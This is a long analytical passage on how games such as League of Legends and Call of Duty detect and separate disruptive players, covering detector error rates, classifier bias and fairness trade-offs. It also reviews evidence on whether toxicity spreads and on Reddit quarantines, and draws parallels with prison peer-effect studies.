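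Riot says it leans toward caution. Leung-Harrison, whose name in the game is Phroxzon, wrote in the 2025 post that he would rather explain why the system missed someone than why it punished an innocent player. In *Phroxzon encourages players to report bad behavior*, Marchoude reported that Leung-Harrison described the detector's early period as a phase for making sure there were no false positives. These statements make the more favorable readings of the figure more plausible, but they don't establish any of them.

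The figure also lacks a unit, such as per match or per player. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent player in 2,000 in each match, and the errors fell at random, someone who played 500 matches a year would have a 22 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. Smith reported that the system relies on patterns over time, so that estimate is probably too high for most people. But errors do not fall at random. Looking at more matches protects someone who had one terrible evening, but not someone whose ordinary way of playing resembles sabotage.

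Simon Hofverberg, who streams League of Legends as Thebausffs, is a well-known example of such a player. In a 2026 interview with Sheep Esports, Leung-Harrison discussed a related tool that ends a match early when someone has ruined it. He said Riot was aiming for a success rate above 99 percent and would at first avoid subjective cases such as Hofverberg's, because dying a dozen times while collecting a lot of gold could be a valid way to play. In November, *Thebausffs' League of Legends Accounts Are All Temporarily Suspended* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that Riot had suspended all of Hofverberg's accounts for three days. Riot's notice cited player reports and an automated finding that one account had idled, given up early or hurt its team's chances. In his last match before the suspension, he had three kills and 18 deaths.

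The player may well have deserved his suspension. Earlier that week he had died 22 times in a match, and a critic on social media complained that Riot was sparing him. But nobody can say whether the detector was right about him until someone decides what counts as trying to win. If Riot measured the detector's accuracy only on cases where everyone would agree, the figure does not cover players like him.

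An accuracy figure also doesn't necessarily carry over to a different game. In July 2026, GRYOnline.pl's *Graczy LoL Classic zaczęły dopadać absurdalne bany, a moderacja nie widzi problemu* described a wave of bans among innocent testers of League Classic shortly before its release. The article blamed faulty protection systems and explained that this happens when an old game runs with new systems. A detector tuned to how people play the current game may well misread people playing a different one.

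Riot has given undefined figures before. In MIT Technology Review's *A Video-Game Algorithm to Solve Online Abuse* (2015), Jeffrey Lin, then Riot's lead designer of social systems, claimed "a healthy 1 in 5,000 false-positive rate" for the company's chat detection. He did not say whether that meant one error per 5,000 punishments, innocent players or matches.

### Sorted because of someone else

Activision puts suspected cheaters in a separate pool called Limited Matchmaking. In March 2025 it said it had flagged under 0.15 percent of players, so even if every flag were wrong, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than 15 players in every 10,000. Activision says it reverses any action it finds unwarranted, but it has not published the share of flagged accounts it later clears, so its figures do not show what share of flagged players cheat. Its total of more than 228,000 bans since the release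 of Black Ops 6 does not show this either, because Activision bans most cheaters as soon as it detects them.

Activision reported in September 2025 that over 75 percent of the players in the pool had come in through parties with flagged friends, which means at least three unflagged players for every flagged one. If 1,500 players in a game of a million were flagged, at least 4,500 others would be in the pool with them. This estimate combines figures from March and September, and the flagged share may have changed in between. Activision also did not say whether the 75 percent describes the pool at one moment or everyone who passed through it over some period. A count over a period would include many people who played one match with a flagged friend and left.

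The software never flagged these companions, so they are not strictly false positives. Some may know they are playing with a cheater, and Activision may take away ranking points that players won alongside one. Still, they get the same opponents as the suspects. Even if every flag were correct, the party rule would put three or more people in the pool for each person the software flagged.

A label can also follow a piece of equipment to a new owner. Litchfield (2026), in *Valorant player claims to have inherited hardware ban through secondhand CPU*, reported that a player of Riot's shooter Valorant said his used processor came with a ban. Riot's head of anti-cheat disputed parts of the story. If the player's account is true, the original ban could have been correct and still have affected the wrong person.

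### Reports, and the people who judge them

Many of these systems rely on user reports, which are often mistaken. Activision found that most cheating reports in Warzone named console players, few of whom it catches cheating. It responded partly by adding details to the replay players see after they die, such as whether the attacker had an enemy marked on the map or had heard an unsilenced gun. This addresses false reports that players reasonably make from too little information, but it will not stop people who report out of spite.

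Riot Games wrote in *An Update on Player Dynamics* that it received about 240 million player reports a month in 2021, and acknowledged that some were malicious and others were about people who had merely played badly. In its figures for text chat, 120 million matches had at least one report, and Riot found a violation in 13 million of them, or 11 percent. The reports in the other 89 percent were not necessarily false, because the software misses some abuse and players may report things that are unpleasant but within the rules. Still, a system that punished people on the basis of a single report would probably punish many who had broken no rule.

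Requiring more reports helps, though less than one might expect. Riot once ran a Tribunal in which experienced League players judged those with more than a few hundred reports against them. Between 100 and 150 reviewers voted on each case, which included up to five matches in which the player had been reported. *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015) covers Tribunal results from North America, western Europe and South Korea, with 10.9 million reports on 1.46 million players. Reviewers pardoned 19 percent of the accused in North America, 14 percent in western Europe and 15 percent in South Korea. For spamming in South Korea, they pardoned 26 percent.

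A pardon rate is only a rough guide to how many of the accused were innocent. The reviewers saw only matches that had drawn complaints, along with the category of each complaint, which may have biased them toward guilt. But they read insults in a log rather than receiving them during a match, so they may also have pardoned behavior that did hurt someone. Kwak and colleagues interpret the pardons as a difference in perception between people who experience toxic behavior and neutral judges. If they are right, errors can't be counted until someone decides whose perception to use as the standard.

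The number of reports also depends on things other than conduct. In the Tribunal data, a typical match with any reports had only one, although at least four teammates could have filed one. In cases where a player had died on purpose or helped the other side, which benefits the opponents, the odds that an opponent filed a report were about 16 times higher if someone had used the word "report" in the chat that both teams could see. Whether a player reaches a threshold number of reports therefore depends partly on whether a teammate asked others to report them.

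Losing also seems to affect who gets reported. Players reported for deliberately dying or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15 percent of the matches concerned, although matchmaking aims for even odds. This is partly because sabotage loses matches. The researchers expected that frustrated teammates would also accuse innocent players after a loss, and that reviewers would pardon more of those cases, but reviewers pardoned fewer. This is evidence against the idea that losing teams' accusations are mostly false. However, the reviewers could see each player's performance, and a poor score may also have influenced their decisions.

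According to MIT Technology Review, Riot found that 98 percent of the Tribunal's verdicts matched those of its own staff, and the team then applied machine learning to the cases. The high agreement suggests that players and staff judged cases consistently, but both groups could have made the same mistakes, and a classifier trained on the verdicts would learn those mistakes too.

### Who bears the errors

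Tribunal reviewers pardoned 17 percent of reports of verbal abuse and offensive language in South Korea, 14 percent in North America and 10 percent in western Europe. Kwak and colleagues suggest that Korean reviewers sympathized more with players who abused a weak teammate, though they did not test that explanation against others, such as differences in what people reported. A single classifier trained on all three regions would apply one standard to regions whose players judge abuse differently.

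Research on toxicity classifiers has found more direct evidence of unequal error. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found that a model trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Words for identities were disproportionately common in the abusive comments it was trained on, so the model learned to treat those words as signs of abuse. Adding harmless sentences that contained them to the training data reduced the problem. In a game, the uncorrected model would tend to flag gay players for mentioning that they are gay.

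Dialect causes a similar error that is harder to fix. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied widely used collections of posts that human annotators had labeled as offensive or harmless. Models trained on these collections were up to twice as likely to label a post offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came from the annotators' labels, so more data labeled the same way would not have helped. Annotators labeled fewer of these posts offensive when the researchers prompted them to consider the writer's likely dialect or race.

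Language models read context much better than those older classifiers, and platforms increasingly use them as moderators, but they often disagree with one another. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people through seven moderation systems, including general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The systems gave identical sentences markedly different scores, and the gaps were especially wide for some groups. The study used artificial sentences rather than game chat, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Disagreement also doesn't show which system is wrong, but it does mean that whether a company flags a remark about one group can depend on which supplier it chose.

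Even an unbiased detector may be unable to treat groups equally in every respect. Suppose a game has two regional servers with 10,000 players each. On the North server 1,000 players abuse others, and on the South server 200 do. The detector catches 80 percent of abusers on each server but also flags some innocent players. The company can give the servers the same precision or the same chance that an innocent player gets flagged, but not both.

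| What the company equalizes | Server | Abusers flagged | Innocent players flagged | Precision | Chance of a flag for an innocent player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | North | 800 | 200 | 80% | 2.2% |
| Precision | South | 160 | 40 | 80% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a wrong flag | North | 800 | 90 | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of a wrong flag | South | 160 | 98 | 62% | 1% |

If flags are equally precise on both servers, the same share of flagged players are innocent on each, but an innocent player in the North is more than five times as likely to be flagged as one in the South. If innocent players are equally likely to be flagged on both servers, a flagged player from the South is much more likely to be innocent than one from the North. Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this conflict arises for any imperfect classifier when base rates differ.

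The same is true of scores. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 turn out to be offenders, and likewise for every other score and in every group. The average score in a group then equals the group's base rate, π. If x is the average score of offenders and y the average score of innocent players,

π = πx + (1 − π)y, which gives y / (1 − x) = π / (1 − π)

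When two groups have different base rates, a calibrated score must give innocent players, offenders or both a different average in each group. If both averages were the same across the groups, calibration would make the base rates equal too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where every offender scores 1 and every innocent player scores 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

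With a better detector, the conflict does less harm but remains. If precision were 99 percent on both servers, an innocent player's chance of being flagged would fall to 0.09 percent in the North and 0.02 percent in the South. Innocent players in the North would still be more than five times as likely to be flagged, but very few would be.

All of this assumes the base rates are known, but companies usually estimate them from reports and past bans. If players in the North report more readily, or if the software misreads their dialect, their server will appear to have more abusers than it does, and a score that looks calibrated against those records will be wrong about real conduct. A company could check for this by having people who know the dialect review a random sample of matches from each server, including matches that nobody reported. Reviewing a random sample of bans would also let it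 estimate its precision.

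## Do games and social platforms improve when disruptive users are separated?

Even if software flagged only the right people, separating them would be worthwhile only if it made someone better off. Supporters argue that a few users cause much of the harm, that bad conduct spreads, and that everyone else deserves to be left in peace. Opponents reply that grouping offenders together makes them behave worse, and that most bad conduct comes from people who would never be separated.

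### How much of the harm comes from a few people?

When Twitter began demoting some replies in May 2018, it said that less than 1 percent of accounts made up most of those reported for abuse, and that much of what people reported didn't break its rules.

In League of Legends, disruptive behavior is spread more widely. According to GamesRadar+'s *League of Legends outlines new measures to improve player behavior*, Hana Dinh, who led Riot's work on behavioral systems, wrote in 2022 that 5 percent of players were consistently disruptive. The other 95 percent, who usually behaved well, drew 86 percent of the reports. Habitual offenders drew about three times as many reports per player on average, but separating all of them would have removed only 14 percent of reports from the main pool. Reports are a crude measure because a death threat counts the same as a complaint about a bad match, so habitual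 offenders may cause a larger share of the worst abuse.

Research on Call of Duty also suggests that a player's record is a weaker guide to toxic speech than one might expect. Listening to every voice conversation is expensive, so *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games* (Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2025) tested ways to choose whom to monitor. It used 207 million records from the first month of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, each covering one player in one match. One method sampled players and kept monitoring anyone it had caught once. The other predicted toxic speech from eight facts known before the match, including the player's skill, recent reports, and whether friends were on the team. The second method caught more toxic speech for any given amount of monitoring.

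Players with a friend on their team had nearly five times the odds of toxic speech, though this may be because people talk more among friends. The comparison does not fully separate the effect of the situation from that of the person, because recent reports partly reflect the person's own behavior, and one past offense is a cruder measure than a behavior score. But it suggests that a system that sorts people only by past offenses will miss a lot of bad conduct.

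### Does bad conduct spread?

In *Viral Vitriol* (2020), Shen and colleagues reported a pattern in the tank game World of Tanks that suggests toxicity spreads from player to player. The pattern does not show that one player's conduct caused another's, because friends who enjoy abusing people may team up, or an infuriating opponent may provoke both teammates. Teammates also influence each other, so a simple comparison cannot separate one player's effect on a teammate from the teammate's effect on that player.

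Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024), in *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, addressed this problem by looking at how each teammate behaved in other matches. Suppose Ana is paired with Ben. Ben's record in matches without Ana can't reflect an opponent who annoyed both of them. If Ana is toxic more often with partners who have bad records in other matches than with partners who have good ones, the partners' conduct is the likely cause. Statisticians call a record used this way an instrumental variable. One weakness is that Ana might have affected how Ben behaved in matches after theirs. The researchers' next study used only earlier matches.

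The 2024 study covered 19.1 million records of nearly 2 million players of Call of Duty: Warzone in September and October 2023. Software called ToxMod flagged toxic speech in the voice chat of about 0.25 percent of the records. In teams of two, a toxic teammate raised a player's chance of toxic speech by 7.4 percentage points. Among strangers paired by the matchmaker, the increase was 2.9 points, with an uncertainty range of about 0.6 to 5.2.

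The figure for strangers matters most for sorting, because matchmaking chooses only strangers. A hundred toxic strangers would lead about three of their partners to become toxic too. That is about 29 times the average rate of toxic speech in those pairs, but it is still small because the average rate is so low.

A second study, *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025), covered 56.5 million records of 4.5 million players in Modern Warfare III's main team mode during the month after the game's release in November 2023. It separated the effects by who was toxic and whether the listener's team won. An earlier version was called *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (2024). The table shows the average effect of hearing one toxic player.

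| Who was toxic | Rise in the listener's chance of toxic speech, after a win | After a loss | Added time before the listener's next match, after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent | 5.5 points | 13.8 points | 24 hours | 61 hours |
| Any teammate | 7.8 points | 8.5 points | 17 hours | 16 hours |
| A teammate from another party | 1.6 points | 2.1 points | 23 hours | 18 hours |
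| A teammate from the same party | 60 points | 69 points | no significant change | no significant change |

Among teammates, toxic speech spreads mostly between friends who chose to play together. Matchmaking normally keeps these groups together, so separating strangers by conduct would not prevent that spread. It could affect the spread between opponents, because the matchmaker chooses them. Losing players are much more likely than winners to respond to a toxic opponent with toxic speech of their own, which Morrier and colleagues interpret as retaliation.

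Mahmassani works for Activision, which supplied the data. About a third of the flagged incidents have no record of who heard the toxic speech. The researchers checked a later period with complete records and found similar proportions across sources and match outcomes, which makes it less likely that the gaps skewed the comparison.

The effects of toxicity may outlast a match. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, followed 1,358 Dota 2 players through 51,771 player-match records and found that exposure to toxicity predicted a player's own toxicity in later matches. Teammates had a far stronger influence than opponents. Longer gaps between matches did not weaken the spread of explicit abuse, and they strengthened the spread of subtler hostility from teammates. This gives some reason to doubt that a cooling-off period is enough, though people who take long breaks may differ from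 those who don't. Cheating may also spread. Kim and Tsvetkova (2021), in *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization*, found that it spread both to players who saw others cheat and to players who were victims of cheating.

### Separation can move abuse without reducing it

If bad conduct spreads, separating the worst players might seem certain to reduce the total. The model that Morrier and colleagues used for Warzone implies otherwise. For teammates 1 and 2, it can be written as

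y₁ = a₁ + βy₂ and y₂ = a₂ + βy₁

where y is a player's chance of toxic speech in a match, a is the player's own tendency, and β is the effect of a toxic teammate. Adding the two equations gives

y₁ + y₂ = (a₁ + a₂) / (1 − β)

The total for a pair depends only on the two players' own tendencies and β, so the sum over all pairs in the game is the same no matter who plays with whom.

Suppose two hostile players each have a tendency of 30 percent, two peaceful players have a tendency of zero, and β is 0.08. If each hostile player is paired with a peaceful one, the hostile players are toxic in 30.2 percent of matches and the peaceful ones in 2.4 percent. If the hostile players are paired with each other, each is toxic in 32.6 percent of matches and the peaceful players are never toxic. Separating them leaves the total amount of toxicity unchanged, but it lowers a peaceful player's chance of having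 a toxic teammate from about 30 percent to zero and raises a hostile player's from 2.4 percent to 32.6 percent.

Separation would reduce total toxicity if a toxic partner affected habitual offenders less than peaceful players, perhaps because habitual offenders are already toxic most of the time, and would increase it if they were easier to provoke. Morrier and colleagues estimated an average effect, which doesn't show which group is more affected. Researchers have studied the question more directly in prisons and schools.

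The evidence is stronger for a benefit to the people who no longer meet the offenders. According to the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against hate, players commonly respond to hate speech in games either by laughing along or retaliating, or by muting the speaker, leaving the match or giving up the game. The delays in the table are consistent with this. Players normally start their next match about four hours later on average, a figure that combines people who play on immediately with people who return the next day. Hearing a toxic opponent after a loss adds 61 hours to that average.

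These encounters are rare, however. In any one match, a player had less than a 0.1 percent chance of hearing speech that ToxMod flagged from opponents, and the same was true for teammates. The 61-hour effect therefore averages only a few minutes per match across all lost matches. The actual effect is probably larger, because the software seems to flag mainly the most severe speech and does not detect hostile play.

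### The case against a prisoner's island

Riot Games' *Banished to Prisoner's Island* (2017) gives two objections to a prisoner's island for disruptive players, one of which is that it would prevent reform. Riot said that most negativity comes from a misstep, and that it couldn't put ten players who were even occasionally unsportsmanlike into still worse matches and expect them to improve. It thought it owed them frank feedback instead, but admitted that its feedback system fell short, because the card it sent penalized players explained what others objected to but not how to change.

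Riot's other objection was that playing in a small pool is miserable, because long waits and uneven teams are hard to avoid. It also did not want to divert staff from work it believed in, such as detecting players who die on purpose. Riot offered no data for its claim about reform, and the post does not compare players who went to a separate pool with similar players who did not.

Kimberly Voll went further in the 2026 webinar that Thriving in Games Group summarized, calling a prisoner's island a "holding pen" that hardens bad habits and makes them seem normal, so they turn up in other games and modes. She gave no data either. The spillover she fears would be especially hard to detect because each company sees only its own games.

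Embark Studios has argued that matching by playstyle makes ARC Raiders more enjoyable. This does not really contradict Voll's claim, since Embark puts everyone on a sliding scale and Voll is describing a closed pool of offenders. Riot's and Voll's claims are also about conduct rather than enjoyment, and aggressive players could enjoy matches with one another while becoming more aggressive. Embark has the data to test both enjoyment and conduct, since it asks players about their rounds and records how they treat one another.

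*Sympathy for the Devil* (Liu, Tang and Williams, 2025) combined a survey of 1,217 World of Tanks players with five months of records from the game's North American server. Players who drew more reports tended to feel less part of the community, and players who felt that way tended to play less afterward. This gives Riot's argument some support, because people who no longer feel they belong may care less about a community's rules. But the study is correlational, and it measured how much people played, not whether they behaved better. Other players might also prefer that some of the reported players leave.

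### Riot's later course

Since 2017 Riot has punished disruptive players more harshly, mostly through bans. Dinh conceded in 2022 that Riot's detection and penalties were not having enough effect, and promised models that could detect up to ten times as much verbal abuse. In 2025 Riot introduced a new system for detecting deliberately ruined matches, and bans for that offense rose about tenfold.

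In 2026, Riot Games announced that hate speech, threats of violence and severe aggression in chat would lead to bans from play, where previously the penalty had been a chat ban. Players had complained that people who said awful things could start another match at once, and Riot agreed. Mild insults would still not lead to a ban, though repeated ones could bring lesser punishments. Riot also planned to let players report abuse that continued in private messages after a match.

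This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because Riot's 2017 post had already said that it kept bans for players with no interest in improving. A ban also avoids both of Riot's objections to the prisoner's island, since it separates offenders from other players without putting them together. Banned players can still open new accounts, which Riot has tried to prevent by acting against account sharing and "smurfing", where skilled players use secondary accounts to face weaker opponents.

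A separate queue would be a bigger change. Smith reported for FinalBoss in April 2026 that Riot planned to send repeat offenders to their own ranked queue and bar them from other modes. Riot's announcement about chat bans does not mention such a queue, so the evidence for the plan is Smith's report. Smith called it the closest League has come to a prisoner's island and asked whether it would attract smurfs and have long waits.

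The waits could be very long. If Riot limited the queue to the roughly 0.1 percent of players it counts as repeated, egregious offenders, about ten of every 10,000 people waiting to play would be eligible. A League match takes ten players, so all of them would have to play together regardless of skill or location. Riot could shorten the wait by admitting more people, but it would then be confining players whose conduct was less serious.

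### What Twitter and Reddit measured

In 2018 Twitter began judging accounts by signals other than the content of their posts, such as whether the owner had confirmed an email address, whether one person had opened several accounts at once, and whether an account kept mentioning people who did not follow it. Replies from accounts that looked suspect stayed on the site, but readers had to click to show more replies to see them. Twitter said that in early tests abuse reports fell by 4 percent in search and 8 percent in conversations.

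Those are modest gains for a change that required no bans. But fewer people saw the demoted replies, so reports would have fallen even if the people who wrote them were as abusive as before. The figures suggest that readers benefited, but they don't show how the demoted users responded. Some of those users may have done nothing wrong beyond not confirming their email address.

Studies of Reddit separate the effects on newcomers and existing members more clearly. Reddit consists of communities called subreddits. A quarantined subreddit no longer appears in the main feed or search results, and visitors must click past a warning to enter. Reddit quarantined r/TheRedPill, a forum about men's "sexual strategy" where misogyny was common, in September 2018, and r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in June 2019.

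In *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2020) examined about 11 million posts from the six months before and after each quarantine. They projected the earlier trend in activity past the quarantine and compared it with what happened. To check for changes across Reddit, they repeated the analysis for each quarantined community on 100 other subreddits where many of the same people posted.

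The number of newcomers who posted fell by 80 percent in r/TheRedPill and 58 percent in r/The_Donald. Total posts fell by 52 percent in r/TheRedPill but rose by 4 percent in r/The_Donald, a change that was not unusual among the comparison subreddits. Neither community's use of hateful language changed significantly. The researchers measured this with lists of 1,300 misogynistic and 100 racist terms, which would miss hatred expressed in other words. In a check of 200 posts containing listed terms, most were misogynistic or racist.

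These results suggest that quarantine protected people who had not yet joined but did little to reform existing members. Reddit had wanted reform too, telling r/TheRedPill's moderators that leaving quarantine would require a sustained reduction in misogyny. The comparison subreddits saw no general surge in posts or newcomers, so there was no sign that the quarantines had just moved the activity there.

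*Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) examined r/The_Donald's most committed members, the 2,239 people who had posted there every week for 30 weeks before the quarantine. They were about 1 percent of everyone who posted but wrote more than half of the comments. After the quarantine, they wrote 27 percent fewer comments in the subreddit than the researchers' model predicted. The share of their comments that an automated Google tool rated severely toxic fell at first, but it soon began to climb and was above its old level after about six months.

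Trujillo and Cresci conclude that the quarantine increased toxicity in the long run, but their figures also allow a milder reading. Toxicity was already rising before the quarantine, and over the following 30 weeks the average share of severely toxic comments was about 6 percent below the model's forecast. The quarantine may have temporarily interrupted that rise without causing a new one.

Eight months after the quarantine, Reddit also restricted who could post in r/The_Donald, and some members moved to a separate website. The committed members who stayed on Reddit posted less elsewhere, but about 3 percent more of their comments were severely toxic than the model forecast. Right-leaning outlets' share of their politically slanted news links rose from 51 percent before the quarantine to 63 percent after the restriction. The protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 complicate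 these results, but the rise in severely toxic comments remained when the researchers excluded that period.

The fall in newcomers may not carry over to games. A warning or a missing search result can put people off joining a subreddit, but software assigns players to matchmaking pools. The Reddit evidence is more relevant to people already in a separated group, and it gives little reason to expect that isolating them will improve how they speak.

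### Penalties and rewards as alternatives

A prompt penalty can stop abuse that separation would only move to another pool of players. When Dota 2 cuts off an abusive player's chat in the middle of a match, the abuse can't continue or spread through chat. However, a chat ban doesn't prevent sabotage, and a player who can no longer insult teammates may turn to it instead.

As an earlier alternative to separation, Riot locked negative players out of ranked matches until their behavior improved. Rock Paper Shotgun's *LoL* reported that, after the restrictions began, the share of ranked matches with severe negativity fell by 47 percent to 0.8 percent, which implies about 1.5 percent beforehand. The share with moderate negativity fell from an eighth to a tenth. These figures cover only ranked matches, and some of the drop must come from moving offenders into unranked ones.

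Riot's social systems team deliberately put restricted players in unranked games. Most unranked players behaved well, and the team hoped that a few restricted players among them would feel pressure to conform. It also limited how many messages restricted players could send per match, so that they had to choose between coordinating with teammates and insulting them. This is nearly the opposite of a "prisoner's island", which puts disruptive players in a separate pool. Riot's attempt to reform these players exposes ordinary players to people whom a separate pool would have kept away, though the message limit reduces what they have to put up with.

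Riot's method also fits an older idea from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whom Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite. Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources. She argued that penalties that start small and can end in banishment may work far better than a heavy penalty for a first offense, particularly when the people imposing them know the offender's circumstances. Software can easily apply gradual penalties, but it rarely has much information about those circumstances.

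Prosocial design tries to make good conduct more attractive before anyone offends. Voll suggests looking for places where a game can make being a good teammate more fun, and thinks such small choices can shift a game's norms. Riot tried surprise rewards, on the theory that players who know the schedule will behave well only when a reward is due. It expected the rewards to affect neutral players most. If so, they would usefully complement penalties in League, where neutral players drew most of the reports. But in 2022 Dinh admitted that Riot had failed to update its system for honoring good teammates, and promised an exclusive character skin for players who reached the system's top level.

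A company could test conduct-based matching by randomly choosing which players get it. Morrier and colleagues say it would be unethical and impractical to expose players to toxicity at random, but in this trial the rest would keep their usual matches. The company would have to track both offenders and everyone else, including after the offenders left the separate pool. In its account of the Trust Factor trial in Counter-Strike, Valve did not say how much reports fell or what happened to the players with the lowest scores.

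## What happens to people who are grouped with others like them?

The evidence from games does not settle Riot's argument that a separate pool keeps disruptive players from reforming. Prisons and schools have sorted people by predicted conduct or ability for far longer, and researchers have followed some of those people for years. Around 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham was already warning that prisons could become "schools of crime", as Johnsen and Khoury (2023) recall in *Peer Effects in Prison*, their study of Norwegian prisoners.

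Higher rearrest rates among people from higher-security prisons do not by themselves prove Bentham right, because officials choose a prison by looking at the person's record. Among people who left US federal prisons in the first half of 1987, police rearrested 38 percent of the minimum-security group within three years, 55 percent of the low-security group and 60 percent of those held at higher levels. But according to an early draft of Chen and Shapiro's *Does Prison Harden Inmates?* (2002), 81 percent of the low-security group had earlier convictions, against 58 percent of the minimum-security group. The low-security group would probably have had more arrests wherever officials had put them.

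*Associations between prisons and recidivism* (2022), a national study from Sweden, suggests that much of such a gap can come from differences in who is sent to each prison. People leaving some medium-security prisons reoffended at up to twice the rate of people leaving a comparison prison. When the researchers compared the same person after stays in different prisons, the differences disappeared for all but one prison, where the rate was 30 percent higher. A fivefold gap among low-security prisons also disappeared. This method can only use people who went to prison more than once, and the study compared prisons of the same security level, so it provides little evidence about whether a stricter level does harm.

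### The California experiment

Random assignment deals with the problem most directly because groups formed by chance should be similar at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the placement. California's prison system did this almost by accident between November 1998 and April 1999, while testing a new way to score incoming prisoners. Officials used the new method for men with odd identification numbers and the old method for men with even ones.

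The two systems gave most men the same rating, but the old system rated 561 men suitable for Level I, the lowest of four security levels, while the new system rated them suitable for Level III. Their placement therefore depended on whether a number was odd or even, and 297 entered Level I prisons while 264 entered Level III prisons. The Level III men lived under tighter restrictions, among prisoners with more serious records.

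Over the next two years, the share of men who broke prison rules did not differ significantly between custody levels. Bad influence from other prisoners may matter less than people think, or the stricter custody may have offset it.

Gaes and Camp (2009), in *Unintended Consequences*, found that the men sent to Level III were more likely to return to prison after release. Roodman (2017), in *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, a review that reanalyzed many studies in this field, reports that at any given time after release, a Level III man who was still free was 31.1 percent more likely to go back than a Level I man. The standard error was 10 percent, so the plausible range is roughly 11 to 51 percent. If 40 percent of the Level I men returned within some period, this estimate would mean that about 49 percent of the Level III men did, with a range of about 43 to 54 percent.

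Roodman found that the Level III men served 16.3 months on average and the Level I men 23.0, and that the Level III men were a year younger when they left. These differences arose after the random assignment, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because parole boards counted harsher conditions as a substitute for time. Younger people reoffend more, so the age difference would exaggerate the harm of Level III. But Roodman's review concludes that more time inside tends to increase later crime, and if that holds here, the shorter stays would have hidden some of the harm. Because of these differences, he gave the experiment less weight than its random design would normally justify.

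Gaes and Camp blamed separating prisoners into "homogeneous risk pools", which is very close to the argument against a prisoner's island. But their experiment can't establish their claim, because Level III changed the men's conditions as well as the people they were held with.

### Either side of a cutoff

When nobody will assign people at random, researchers can compare people just above and just below a score cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity design. US federal prisons gave each new prisoner points for things such as the severity of the offense, past violence and past escapes. A total of 6 or less pointed to minimum security, and 7 to 9 pointed to low security, the next level up. Someone with 7 points is probably much like someone with 6, but is far more likely to be placed in low security. If rearrests rise smoothly with the score and then jump at 7, the placement is the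 most likely reason.

In a later version of *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, Chen and Shapiro (2006) applied the method to 948 federal prisoners. The table shows one-year rearrests for people close to the cutoff, using figures from the published study that Roodman reproduces.

| Scores compared | People | Held above minimum security | Rearrested within a year | Implied effect of higher security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
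| 4–6 and 7–9 | 170 and 85 | 45% and 93% | 22% and 32% | 21 points |
| 5–6 and 7–8 | 91 and 52 | 47% and 94% | 20% and 35% | 32 points |
| 6 and 7 | 44 and 32 | 52% and 97% | 23% and 34% | 26 points |

The last column adjusts for how often officials overrode the score. In the first row, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of higher security by 48 percentage points and the chance of rearrest by 10. If the cutoff affected rearrests only through placement, the 48 people in every 100 whose placement changed must account for all 10 extra rearrests. Higher security therefore raised their chance of rearrest by 10 / 48, or about 21 points. The estimates stay fairly steady as the comparison narrows, but the last row is based on only 76 people and is not statistically significant.

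In a fuller model that used every score, the estimated effect was to roughly double the rate of rearrest. With controls for traits such as education and earlier convictions, the estimated increase fell to about 50 percent, and Chen and Shapiro could no longer rule out zero effect. Their 2002 draft stated that worse conditions increase crime. The published version, *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (Chen and Shapiro 2007), concluded more cautiously that harsher conditions do not reduce later crime and may increase it.

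Their best check used 211 prisoners in medical facilities. Officials scored these people like everyone else but did not house them by score, so a jump at 7 among them would have pointed to a hidden difference between people above and below the cutoff. There was no jump, but only 36 of them had scores of 6 or 7. Roodman also cautioned that the score includes expected time in prison, so the comparison may mix the effect of more time in prison with the effect of harsher conditions. He still thought the result was more likely right than wrong.

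Cutoff studies of conduct inside prison are harder to reconcile. *Essays on the Effects of Correctional Policies on Prison Misconduct* (Tahamont, 2013) found that men in California prisons just over the cutoff into Level III were 8 percentage points less likely to receive a serious-violation report than men just under it in Level II. Nearly all of the difference came from the least serious of these violations, and Tahamont suspected that Level III guards had other priorities and wrote up fewer of them. The study detected no effect at the cutoff between Level III and Level IV. However, *The Effects of Prisons on Inmate Misconduct and Later Outcomes* (Caceres Bravo, 2024) cites the journal version, Tahamont (2019), for the opposite result, that higher security increases minor infractions. Reported misconduct depends on what guards write up as well as on what prisoners do.

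### The same building with different people

To isolate the effect of peers, a researcher needs to compare similar people who live in the same conditions with different peers. Prisons make this possible because people constantly arrive and leave. Two burglars with similar records might serve time in the same prison six months apart, one when many of the other prisoners are burglars and the other when few are.

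Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Pozen (2007), in *Building Criminal Capital behind Bars*, used these changes to study 8,216 young people, all under 18, whom 169 Florida juvenile facilities released between mid-1997 and mid-1999. Like the voice-chat researchers, they judged each person's peers by what they had done elsewhere, in this case the offenses on their records before they entered. For burglary, the model amounts to

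chance of a new burglary charge = usual level for that facility and that kind of record + β × share of peers with a burglary record

with one β for young people who already had a burglary on their record and another for those who did not. The method fails if facilities receive riskier newcomers at the same times as they hold riskier peers. Bayer and colleagues checked by predicting each person's risk from age, record and neighborhood, and found almost no link between that prediction and the changes in peers within a facility.

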